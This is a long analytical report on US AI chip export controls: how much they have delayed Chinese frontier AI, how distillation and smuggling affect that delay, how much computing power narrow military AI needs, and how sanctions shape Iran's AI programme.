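A value of 10 for r is reasonable. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Methods have improved at a similar rate. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 took about a sixth of the training compute of the original GPT-4, released two years earlier, and scored higher on Epoch AI's index. This implies that methods improved at least 2.5-fold a year. If the true figure is about 3, then r is 3.3 × 3, or about 10.

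*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by Rhodium Group, gives several values for k. The study compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms, including chips they rent abroad. The table shows the lag in months.

| k | Where the value comes from | r = 4 | r = 10 | r = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Rhodium Group, 2030: rentals allowed through American cloud companies, and Chinese chip production succeeds | 10 | 6 | 4 |
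| 5 | Rhodium Group, 2030: the same policy, but Chinese production disappoints | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| 7 | Epoch AI's national shares since 2022 | 17 | 10 | 8 |
| 12 | Rhodium Group, 2027: firm enforcement and no H200 sales | 22 | 13 | 10 |
| 17 | Rhodium Group, 2030: firm enforcement, and Chinese production disappoints | 25 | 15 | 11 |

Because the formula uses logarithms, large changes in compute change the lag only modestly. When r is 10, doubling the American advantage adds 3.6 months, whether k goes from 3 to 6 or from 6 to 12. Faster progress shortens the lag, since the follower reaches the same level sooner, but the follower is no better off on a given day because it still has the same fraction of the leader's compute.

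The model assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, that k stays constant, and that both sides learn new methods at the same time. It also assumes that the leading developer in each country gets a similar share of the national total. None of these assumptions is quite true. Epoch AI finds that the leading developers use only part of the world's AI compute, so the compute ratio between OpenAI and DeepSeek may differ a lot from the ratio between their countries. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project expects China to be only three to six months behind a country with five times its compute, partly because chips are split among many users.

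If r is 10, the national shares imply a lag of ten months, two or three months longer than Epoch AI and CAISI have measured. Rented chips and distillation could easily explain a difference that small, and so could a small error in r.

### How much of the lag comes from the controls

AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. It tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies. Together, these figures imply a rough American compute advantage of 6.4 times (4 × 1.6), compared with 4 times if spending were the same but there were no controls. If r is 10, the lag is 9.7 months with the controls and 7.2 without them, so the controls account for about two and a half months.

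That is probably too low, because Chinese companies would likely have spent more if they could have bought better chips. Their orders for more than $35 billion of weaker Nvidia graphics cards suggest that the largest firms have money they cannot spend on the chips they want. If they had spent twice as much, k would be 2, the lag would be 3.6 months and the controls would account for six months.

A lower figure is also arguable, because Beijing has kept its companies from buying most of the H200s that Washington would license, so some of the shortage in 2026 is China's own choice. But it is impossible to know whether Beijing would have been so determined to do without American chips if Washington had never withheld them.

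The evidence is consistent with the controls having slowed Chinese frontier AI by roughly two to six months, though the calculation is too crude to rule out a smaller or larger delay. A delay of several years would be hard to reconcile with the evidence, since the whole gap between US and Chinese frontier AI is less than one year.

### What Chinese developers report

Moonshot has released a major model about every six months. It expects that interval to stretch to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story in The Business Times. Even if each new model arrived as close to the frontier as before, a one-year interval would increase the company's average lag by about three months and its lag just before each release by six, because its rivals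 would keep advancing between its releases.

Moonshot's search for chips supports this account. In July 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reported that the company wanted more Blackwells for a model significantly larger than K3. By early November, it was looking to rent Nvidia chips from European cloud companies, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026). Ten days later, BIS released its rule on remote access, which also applies in Europe.

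The Business Times also reports that another Chinese developer, Z.AI, missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One source blamed American companies' safeguards against distillation for part of the delay, and said the new chip rule could push the launch into 2027. In the meantime Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has a quarter as many parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

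SemiAnalysis reported that using Huawei chips had delayed DeepSeek's training of its next model, and that the company still served most of its users on Western hardware. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, sixteen months after V3. Chips may not explain the whole wait, since research projects are delayed for many reasons.

Not all Chinese developers describe domestic chips as inadequate. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim alongside leaked remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, comparing Huawei's systems with Nvidia's. If Meituan's account is right, Chinese hardware can already train large models, and the remaining problem is getting enough of it.

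Companies have reasons to distort these accounts. A developer might exaggerate its chip shortage to persuade Beijing to let in more H200s, or play it down to reassure investors. The detailed reports about Moonshot and Z.AI are fairly believable because neither company gains much from news that its product is late.

### Stockpiles, loopholes and better methods

Chinese developers faced much weaker controls in practice than on paper. DeepSeek's V3 did more than any other model to convince people that the controls had failed, but it was trained on H800s, which the 2022 rule allowed even though they were nearly as powerful as the H100. V3 is therefore evidence that the 2022 limit was badly drawn and that DeepSeek was efficient, but it is little evidence of what DeepSeek could have done with the chips that the October 2023 rule left available.

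Enforcement was late as well. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) calculate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China, nearly nine times the power that Horinger's equipment uses. Renting chips abroad was legal until November 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that a White House official said in July that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips to build K3, and that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. If the official was right, K3 shows how well smuggling worked and is a poor guide to what stricter enforcement would do.

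More efficient methods also let Chinese developers do more with the chips they have, and scarcity gives them a reason to look for them. But American developers can use most of the same ideas and apply them to more chips. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of their models, so rivals can study them, and Chinese researchers have learned a great deal from American papers. An improvement that everyone adopts raises r and leaves k unchanged. It reduces k only if Chinese developers keep it to themselves or need it more.

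### Distillation

A developer distils a stronger model by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers. The stronger model has already done the computation behind those answers, so the developer needs less trial and error and fewer chips. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models.

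On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). One US official told Reuters that the US government regards distillation as the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

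Independent evidence supports some effect from distillation but doesn't settle its size. Lennart Heim, a researcher who studies compute and AI policy, told TIME that he would expect a bigger gap without distillation. Z.AI's delay also supports an effect, since better safeguards apparently slowed the company down. The Decoder sees further support in K3's poor cybersecurity results, which came soon after the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic. This makes some sense, because American companies train their public models to refuse requests for working attacks, so anyone copying their answers would collect few good examples. But Moonshot may have just put less effort into cybersecurity.

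Under the lag formula with r at 10, distillation shortens the lag by 3.6 months if it halves the compute a follower needs, and by about seven months if it cuts that compute to a quarter. If the US official is right, the effect would have to be near the upper end of that range, and a large part of China's recent progress would depend on access that American companies can restrict without help from BIS.

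Distillation helps a country quickly approach the level of an existing model, but it helps much less with surpassing that model and taking the lead.

### Failure, success or a delayed effect

People who think the controls have failed point to how close Chinese models are to American ones. The Next Web (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, in which Anthropic's best model scored 1,503 on Arena in March 2026 and ByteDance's scored 1,464. With that difference, users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. American private investment in AI was 23 times China's. Critics can add that AISI measured a smaller gap in 2026 than in 2025, after three years of mostly tightening rules.

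This is good evidence that the controls have not stopped China from building highly capable models, but weaker evidence that they had no effect. The Arena gap is small partly because users cannot easily tell good answers from slightly better ones, and CAISI found much larger gaps on tests that developers had not seen.

Supporters of the controls point out that American developers have held the lead throughout, and that Chinese companies keep looking for Nvidia chips in other countries at considerable trouble and expense. The companies would be unlikely to do this if compute did not limit them. The American lead is weaker evidence on its own, because American companies also have far more money.

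Others argue that the main effect is still to come. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) notes that leading training runs grew from two chips in 2012 to clusters of hundreds of thousands by 2025. To match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, a Chinese developer might need 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, which would use more electricity and be harder to run as one machine. RAND also considers a country's total compute more important than whether its best model matches a rival's, because the total determines how many copies of a model it can run.

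AI agents, which work through long tasks with little supervision, strengthen that argument. In the simulated network attack, the evaluators let each model use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. With a model of 70 billion parameters, using them all would take one H100 almost ten hours at the speed it sustains in training. Horinger could complete about 200,000 such attempts a day and Colossus 2 nearly 3 million. Both figures would be higher in practice, since agents reread much of the same text and can save the results of processing it, but the ratio would be similar. So two countries with equally good models would differ greatly in how much work those models did.

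The difference would grow further if agents sped up AI research. In the lag formula, the leader's r would then rise above the follower's, and k would increase every year. Rhodium Group describes a dispute over whether AI that builds its own successors would give the leading country a decisive advantage or its effects would spread gradually. It considers such AI not yet possible but perhaps close.

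The prediction of a delayed effect is hard to disprove, because its supporters can always say the effect has not arrived yet. RAND made the prediction in May 2025, and AISI's figures then moved in the opposite direction for a year. The reports from Moonshot and Z.AI are the first sign of a reversal, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap at up to nine months. Even if the gap does widen in 2027, it will be hard to say how much the chip controls contributed, because BIS restricted rented chips just as American companies were getting better at blocking distillation.

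## What chip limits do to military AI

Delaying Chinese frontier AI by a few months weakens China's armed forces only in work that needs frontier models, and many military uses do not need them. Software that finds ships in satellite pictures, steers a drone towards a vehicle or sorts radio signals does one narrow job, so its model can be hundreds or thousands of times smaller than a chatbot's. BIS cited military uses as a main reason for the controls, but it set the limits with large clusters and frontier training in mind.

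### How little computing a narrow task needs

A drone that homes in on a vehicle has to find it in each frame of video. A small detection model might need 10 billion operations per frame, or 0.3 trillion a second at 30 frames a second. With 16-bit numbers, that corresponds to a TPP of about 5, which many phones exceed. The lower tier of controlled chips starts at 1,600. Training the model takes more computing than running it, but a few gaming cards can train it in days.

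Models that classify radio or sonar signals can be about as small, but large language models don't suit this kind of hardware. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, specialists at a Chinese army academy for artillery and air defence judged DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small autonomous vehicles.

### A satellite-image model trained on 16 chips

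Chang Guang Satellite Technology, a Chinese company, operates Jilin-1, a group of satellites that can photograph any place on Earth 38 to 40 times a day. The company's analysts and older software could not keep up with that many pictures. *CGEarthEye* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, July 2025) describes five models that the company built to interpret them. The largest has 1.1 billion parameters, and together they have 2.1 billion.

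The researchers trained the models on 15 million unlabelled images in which each pixel covers 0.75 metres of ground. The software produced up to 15 altered versions of each image by cropping it, changing its colours, hiding patches or substituting a picture of the same place in another season. One copy of the model, the "teacher", processed two large crops. Another copy, the "student", processed the other versions, and training adjusted it until its description of the place matched the teacher's. The model thus learned to recognise a place despite changes in light, season or framing. Users can then add a small component for a particular job, such as detecting objects or spotting what has changed between two dates. Yi and colleagues report the best results to date on ten public sets of test images.

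The work took 150 days on 16 Nvidia A800s, the version of the A100 with slower links that Nvidia made for China:

16 chips × 150 days × 24 hours = 57,600 chip-hours

If the chips averaged 40 percent of their peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second, the total was:

57,600 × 3,600 × 312 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 2.6 × 10²² operations

The 40 percent is an assumption, but even chips running constantly at full speed would have done only 6.5 × 10²² operations. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that researchers often estimate training compute this way, from hardware and running time.

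Our World in Data, citing Epoch AI's estimates, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took more computation to train than any other model, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. But Anthropic has said that most of its recent models used no more than 10²⁶, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

| Model | Training operations | Compared with CGEarthEye |
|---|---|---|
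| CGEarthEye, all five models | 2.6 × 10²² | 1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 160 times |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1,500 times |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Up to 10²⁶ | Up to 3,800 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 36,000 times |

The cluster that Meta used for Llama 3.1 could have trained CGEarthEye in little more than an hour. According to Morrison Foerster, a data centre with Chinese customers comes under the remote-access rule at a TPP of 12,000,000. The model's 16 A800s have a combined TPP of about 80,000, or 0.7 percent of that threshold. If a Chinese company were a foreign data centre's only Chinese customer, it could rent 150 times as much computing power there without reaching the threshold.

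BIS could not fix this by lowering the threshold. Two ordinary servers hold 16 chips, so a limit low enough to cover them would also apply to universities and hospitals all over the world. The rules on military users apply even to a single chip, but officers have struggled to find thousands of missing servers and are unlikely to notice a purchase of two.

Chang Guang probably did not need American chips either. On paper, seven of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs have as much processing power as 16 A800s. By a lower estimate of the 910C's performance from DeepSeek's researchers, it would take nine. Huawei may make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, so the main burden of switching would have been rewriting software.

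Running the finished model takes even less computing power than training it. If the model divides images into squares 14 pixels wide, as many models of this type do, one A800 running the largest version could scan roughly 20,000 square kilometres an hour, enough to cover Taiwan in under two hours. Yi and colleagues also said they would publish the code and the trained models, so other users would not have to repeat the training.

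### What Washington accuses Chang Guang of

In April 2025, State Department spokesperson Tammy Bruce said Chang Guang was "directly supporting Iran-backed Houthi terrorist attacks on US interests", according to The Algemeiner's *US Says Chinese Satellite Firm Supporting Houthi Attacks on American Interests* (2025). The Houthis are an armed movement in Yemen. SpaceDaily reported that Bruce later said the support consisted of satellite imagery, and that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said he was "not aware of the situation".

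The accusation about Iran itself came a year later. *Disrupting Iran's Overseas Military Procurement Networks* (2026), a State Department fact sheet dated 8 May, announced sanctions on Chang Guang under an order on Iran's conventional arms. The department said the company had photographed US and allied military sites in response to Iranian requests during Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against Iran, and had earlier given the Houthis images for targeting US forces. The department had already sanctioned the company in December 2023 under an order on Russia.

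On the same day, the department sanctioned two other Chinese companies over images of the region. In August, it accused the Iranian firm Dadenegar Startup Studio of using commercial Chinese satellite imagery to help Iran's military choose targets, according to Mr. Sanctions' *State Department Press Release and Fact Sheet* (2026).

The accusations against Chang Guang concern images, not AI. Yi and colleagues list "national security surveillance" among the uses of Jilin-1, along with farming, environmental monitoring and city planning, but they do not show that anyone used CGEarthEye in a strike.

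It also doesn't show when the company bought the A800s. The training images date from 2023, so the researchers cannot have had the full set until the end of that year, when sales of the A800 to China already required a licence. But the company could have bought the chips legally before October 2023, or rented them.

If the State Department is right, satellite images helped Iran, and limits on AI chips don't stop satellites from taking them. A model like CGEarthEye would make a satellite image service faster by picking out aircraft or new buildings, so users wouldn't have to wait for an analyst to do it.

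### What the Chinese military asks suppliers for

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publishes many of its requests to suppliers. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) used keywords and a language model to find more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024, then read a large subset themselves.

Many of the requests were for narrow tools. PLA units wanted software to recognise submarines by sonar, to help missiles distinguish targets from background clutter, and to follow at least 350 vehicles at once. Other units wanted large systems that would combine news, social media and sensor data to forecast political events or support commanders' decisions. Most budgets were small, and many deadlines were three to six months away, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting.

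Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by type, because some were vague and others covered several tasks. It is therefore unclear how much of the PLA's demand is for narrow tools. The study also leaves out classified requests and does not show which products worked or entered service.

The PLA buys AI from so many occasional suppliers that BIS's Entity List works poorly against them. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, 1,222 of which won only one.

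WireScreen, a firm that researches Chinese companies, produced the most detailed count of the Chinese military's requests for American chips, using more than 3,800 procurement records from 2019 to 2025. PLA units and academies asked for specific models 540 times, and nearly half of those requests were for Nvidia's A100 or A800, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls* reports that the buyers included units working on nuclear explosion simulations, war games and cyberattacks. One unit wanted A100 servers to run hashcat, a password-cracking program that is not AI but runs well on the same chips.

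*How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) traces 374 companies involved in this trade, including shell firms and businesses that rent out computing power. Costello concludes that the controls caused shortages but did not stop the military's access to American chips. The Wire China points out that the records do not show whether controlled chips reached the military, so the evidence is weaker than his conclusion. The count of 540 requests also starts in 2019, so some may have been made while the sales were still legal.

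Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2024) found no significant fall in the number of AI chips that military-linked buyers acquired after the 2022 controls. This does not show widespread evasion, because the A800 remained legal for a year after those controls and the notices behind the finding mention general types of AI processor that Chinese companies also make.

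Links to the military can be indirect. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (C4ADS, 2026) describes a tender, not yet awarded, in which Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards to operate a container terminal remotely. C4ADS flags the tender because the university has supplied a ship-design institute that belongs to a state-owned defence manufacturer.

Nvidia dismisses the evidence. A spokesperson told The Wire China it was "silly" to suggest that the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs", saying China has more than enough chips of its own for military use. According to Tom's Hardware, another spokesperson told the New York Times that advanced AI systems usually take at least 100,000 chips. That may be true of frontier models, but CGEarthEye used 16 chips. Nvidia's point about Chinese chips is stronger, at least for narrow uses, but if it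 is right, refusing to sell Nvidia chips does little to limit those uses.

### Where chip supply does limit the military

In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick argue that the controls still matter because the PLA gets its best models from civilian companies. They found military requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui province requested a practice network for cyber operations that would use DeepSeek for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Another request was for a DeepSeek system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. If a chip shortage delays DeepSeek's next model, military users like these also get it later.

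Once a company publishes a model, though, a military laboratory needs few chips to run it. In May 2025 one PLA laboratory requested 16 H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics with language models of 70 billion and 32 billion parameters. Those chips add up to about 2 percent of the remote-access threshold. Chinese chips can also do some of this work. 100 Trust, which won one of the largest military contracts for DeepSeek tools, builds its systems mainly on Huawei processors, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

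Chip supply matters much more when the military wants to run a large model on many tasks at once. In cyber operations, for example, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model with published weights, used security fixes that had not yet reached users to write working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, $1,000 buys 400 chip-hours, so 16 H100s could produce about one such attack a day. These attacks stop working once users install the fix. An attacker who wanted 300 of them within two days would need about 2,500 H100s.

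Intelligence work scales in a similar way. Suppose an agency intercepts a billion messages a day, each 100 tokens long. A model with 1 billion parameters could sort them on about six H100s. A model with 70 billion parameters would need about 400, and more if it had to reason about each message. The larger model might catch hints and coded language that the smaller one misses, but an agency short of chips would have to use the smaller model or run the larger one on only some of the messages.

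The table sorts the main military uses by how much chip limits are likely to affect them.

| Military use | What it needs | Likely effect of chip limits |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding a drone to a visible target | A small processor on the drone | Almost none |
| Finding objects in satellite images | A few servers for training, one for use | Very small |
| Classifying radio, radar and sonar signals | A few chips | Very small |
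| Recognising faces and vehicles around a base | A few servers | Very small |
| Translating and summarising documents for one unit | One or two servers and a published model | Small |
| Forecasting events and comparing war plans | A model near the frontier and many runs | Moderate |
| Attacking many computer networks at once | A model near the frontier and thousands of chips | Large |
| Analysing intercepted messages in bulk | A large model and hundreds of chips or more | Large |

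Some systems combine both kinds of use. In a drone swarm, each aircraft can recognise targets with a small model while a large one on the ground assigns the tasks. Unreliability, rather than a shortage of chips, may be what limits the large model. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Chinese military researchers worry that DeepSeek's models give unstable advice, including over-aggressive choices of target.

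Beijing could also give the PLA priority access to scarce chips. The Huawei data centre at Horinger, which has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, could handle any of the workloads in these examples. Civilian developers would then bear most of the shortage, but the military would still be affected later because those developers train the models it uses.

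## What Iran is already denied and what its AI programme runs on

Iran's armed forces also want AI for drones and satellite images, but the United States can already refuse them chips under an embargo that has banned nearly all exports to Iran since May 1995. Nvidia's A100 was therefore off limits to Iranian buyers when it went on sale in 2020, more than two years before the first AI chip rule for China. When the Bureau of Industry and Security issued new rules against Iranian drones in February 2023, it described Iran as "already subject to comprehensive export restrictions".

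The US ban on exports to Iran covers everything, so an exporter has to find an exemption. By contrast, an American company can sell office chairs, car parts or ordinary laptops to most Chinese customers without a licence. It needs one only if the goods are on the control list, or if BIS has restricted the buyer or the use.

### The two American bans

The broader ban comes from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs US sanctions. Its *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* forbid anyone in the United States, and any American abroad, to supply Iran with goods, technology or services. An American company that sells a server to a dealer in Dubai breaks these rules if it has reason to know that the server is meant for Iran. Americans also may not finance or broker such a sale between foreigners.

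The ban includes services, so it also covers rented computing power. BIS needed a new rule in November 2026 to restrict what Chinese companies could rent, but American cloud companies were already forbidden to rent chips to a laboratory in Tehran for training a model. Because Iran is in Country Group D:5, the November rule extends the restrictions on it to data centres that foreigners run.

OFAC has less authority over foreign dealers. Its ban on their re-exports covers only goods exported from the United States, and a server full of Nvidia chips can travel from Taiwan to Dubai without passing through the United States. BIS's rules cover such servers.

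Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 746.7 Iran*, exporters need a BIS licence to send Iran most goods on the Commerce Control List, including AI chips. BIS generally refuses, except for humanitarian purposes or civil aircraft safety. None of the EAR's licence exceptions applies to Iran, so sellers cannot use the notification procedure that BIS created for weaker AI chips. OFAC's ban also covers some goods that need no BIS licence. According to BIS's *Iran export controls*, exporters do not need separate approval from both agencies, because BIS accepts OFAC's.

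### Foreign goods with American content

The lower *de minimis* threshold for Iran brings more foreign-made goods under US control. A $100,000 Turkish machine with $15,000 of controlled American components is subject to the EAR if it is going to Iran, but not if it is going to most other countries. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.4 De minimis U.S. content*, a foreign-made computer above a set performance level that contains certain American chips is also subject to the EAR if it is going to Iran, however small the chips' share of its value.

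The foreign direct product rule matters more for AI chips made in Taiwan. BIS extended it to Iran in February 2023, after investigators found American-branded parts in Iranian drones in Ukraine. The Iran version covered foreign goods made with certain American technology or software in four categories, including electronics and computers. BIS also began requiring licences for some ordinary parts not on the control list, even if no American took part in the sale.

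Congress ordered a wider version, which took effect on 23 July 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Iran Foreign Direct Product Rule* (2024) adds lasers and sensors, marine equipment and aerospace goods. It also covers any sale in which the Iranian government takes part, for example as the buyer or a middleman. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) said the aim was to make it harder for Iran to get parts for military systems such as advanced drones. The change made little difference to AI chips, which were in the electronics category from the start. Even when the Iranian government takes part in a sale, the licence requirement applies only to goods that are in Iran or on their way there.

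### The exemption for internet use

The exemption most relevant to computing lets Iranians communicate online. OFAC issued the best-known version, General License D-2, in September 2022 to help people get around censorship. In May 2024 it moved the terms into section 560.540 of its regulations, which replaced the licence. OFAC (2024) explains that companies may provide messaging, social media, video calls, automated translation and the cloud services that support them. They may not host websites for businesses in Iran, and payroll software does not count as communication. The Iranian government may receive only services and software that are free to the public.

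The exemption also covers phones, laptops and personal computers. Since June 2024, a computer qualifies only if its "adjusted peak performance" is no more than one weighted teraflop. Spare parts and components do not qualify, so the exemption does not cover graphics cards shipped to Iran separately.

Adjusted peak performance, an older measure than TPP, counts only 64-bit arithmetic, which AI hardly uses. A desktop computer with Nvidia's RTX 4080, a gaming card one step below the RTX 4090, could therefore fall under the cap. The card does less than 0.8 trillion 64-bit operations a second, but its TPP is about 3,100, more than 60 percent of the A100's. An Iranian student could run a small model on such a machine, but collecting thousands of them through an exemption for private users would be slow and conspicuous.

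In August 2026 OFAC suspended five general licences, according to Davis Polk's *U.S. continues to ratchet up sanctions against trade with Iran*. They include the licences for conferences and some personal remittances, but OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026) does not list section 560.540. Since 10 September, OFAC has also reviewed individual licence applications for Iran with a presumption of denial, apart from some exceptions, according to MLex's *US tightens Iran sanctions licensing policy, fine for violations* (2026).

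The table compares sales by an American company to a private customer in each country who is not on any restricted list.

| Sale | China | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Office furniture | No licence needed | Banned |
| A gaming card with a TPP below 4,800, sold separately | No licence needed | Banned |
| An Nvidia H200 | Licence, decided case by case | Banned, and applications generally refused |
| An Nvidia B200 | Licence, with a presumption of denial | Banned, and applications generally refused |
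| Rental of 100 H100s to train a model | No licence needed, because it is below the November 2026 threshold | Banned |
| A messaging app | No licence needed | Exempt from the ban |

### Plans and money

Iran's government wants the country to be among the world's ten leading AI powers by 2032. Atwood (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Iran*, describes a 2022 proposal by a state-affiliated research institute to reach that goal with $8 billion of government investment. Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, publicly backed the goal. In its official strategy, the government also expects AI to contribute 12 percent of Iran's economic output, according to *Smart drones and smuggled chips*, a December 2025 report by The National. The government has set up a national AI organisation at the level of the presidency to oversee work in universities, industry and the public sector.

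The National reports that Iran's government has earmarked $115 million for its AI programme, less than 0.6 percent of the $20 billion mentioned in early statements.

The $115 million budget also buys less in Iran than it would elsewhere, because Iranian buyers pay about three times the world price for AI chips. If an H100 and its share of a server cost $30,000 on the open market, they would cost $90,000 in Iran, and the whole budget would buy about 1,300 H100s. Those chips could repeat DeepSeek V3's main training run in about three months but would take more than two years to train Llama 3.1. Iran must also pay for staff, buildings and electricity from the same budget, unless the armed forces or other ministries contribute.

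### The national platform and the GPU farm

On 15 March 2025 Iranian officials presented a prototype of a national AI platform. Nearly 100 researchers and experts had worked on it with Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. Iran International's *Iran unveils national AI platform prototype* (2025) reports that the officials promised language models, AI agents and processing on GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia makes. The platform was supposed to keep working if Iran lost its connection to the global internet. One of the officials, Hamidreza Rabiei, said the platform did not rely on any foreign company's online service. The final version was due in March 2026.

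The officials called the platform open-source, so Iranians may well have adapted its models from foreign ones with published weights rather than trained them from scratch. Adapting a model takes far less computing power than creating one.

The hardware plans are even harder to check. Data Center Dynamics reported that Hossein Afshin, the vice-president for science and technology, planned to open Iran's first GPU data centre by 2025, but noted that it was unclear which GPUs the centre could use. CISTC's *VP*, a report on an Iranian state website, later quoted Afshin as saying that his office had spent a large part of its resources on GPUs in the Iranian year that ended in March 2025. Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September* (apparently September 2025) then quoted him as saying that Iran already had the equipment for a national "GPU farm". None of these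 reports gives the number of chips.

| Official claim | What outsiders can confirm |
|---|---|
| A working prototype of the platform | Journalists reported the ceremony, but there is no published independent test |
| Large GPU purchases in the year to March 2025 | No public record of the models, number or price |
| 12 universities and nearly 20 companies connected to a platform | No independent confirmation |
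| A GPU farm running by late September | No independent confirmation that it opened |

International rankings do not clearly show how advanced Iran is in AI, because they measure different things. The National cites one that puts Iran 15th in the world for AI research publications and another that puts it 91st for its government's readiness to use AI. At the March 2025 ceremony, Hossein Asadi, who represented Sharif University in the platform project, said Iran was not doing well on AI indicators compared with other countries in the region. He mentioned a fall in research articles and slow growth in the number of AI companies.

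### Chips from the grey market

Iran relied on smuggled American hardware before the current programme. In 2021 Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran launched Simorgh, a government-funded supercomputer reportedly 100 times more powerful than earlier Iranian ones. Officials presented it as an Iranian achievement, but Atwood cites reports that it contains American-made chips, which led some people to call it a "black market supercomputer".

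The private sector has the same problem. Alireza Karami, an expert on the industrial use of AI, told The National that Iranian developers end up with smuggled chips and "second-tier solutions", which make their projects slower and less reliable. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, said Iran could smuggle "small batches of legacy chips" but would never match Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which buy Nvidia's Blackwell systems directly. Iran International, drawing on a European Union report, says hardware for Iran's AI comes mainly from the UAE, with some from China, Turkey and India.

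Nobody has published a reliable count of the AI chips in Iran, and there is no public evidence comparable to what Epoch AI used to estimate smuggling into China. The high price of chips in Iran shows that supply falls short of demand, but not how many chips the country has. The price could be the same whether buyers wanted 2,000 chips and found 500, or wanted 20,000 and found 5,000.

Small batches of chips are enough for some purposes. The Chinese company Chang Guang trained its satellite-image models on 16 A800s and later sold Iran a satellite, according to *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI* (Shilov, 2026).

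### What Iran's forces do with AI

Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that protects the ruling system, says it has put AI into its weapons. The National reports that sources linked to the IRGC claim its Ababil-5 and Mohajer-6 drones carry missiles with AI targeting. Mehdi Bakhtiari, a military commentator, told the newspaper that AI also corrects drones' courses in flight and coordinates swarms.

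The war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, should have tested these claims. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026), a July report by a threat-intelligence company, finds that nobody has independently confirmed Iranian use of AI on the battlefield. No published examination of a downed Iranian drone identified AI components between the start of the war and 1 June. Iranian commanders had often talked about AI in their missiles before the war, but during it the IRGC's statements stressed large salvos and a new hypersonic weapon instead.

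This is fairly good evidence that AI was not central to Iran's attacks, but it does not rule out some use. Wreckage may not show what software a missile ran, and neither side has to publish what it finds.

In June 2025 Ukrainian forces shot down an Iranian-designed Shahed drone that Russia had launched and found in it an Nvidia Jetson Orin module, a small computer made for robots, connected to a thermal camera. The module let the drone recognise targets and steer towards them without GPS. Even the most powerful Orin has a TPP of about 1,100, below the lowest threshold in entry 3A090, so the AI chip controls do not cover Orin modules, although the embargo on Iran does. Russia reportedly sent drone components to Iran during the 2026 war. Recorded Future considers it plausible that some had AI features, but has found no confirmation.

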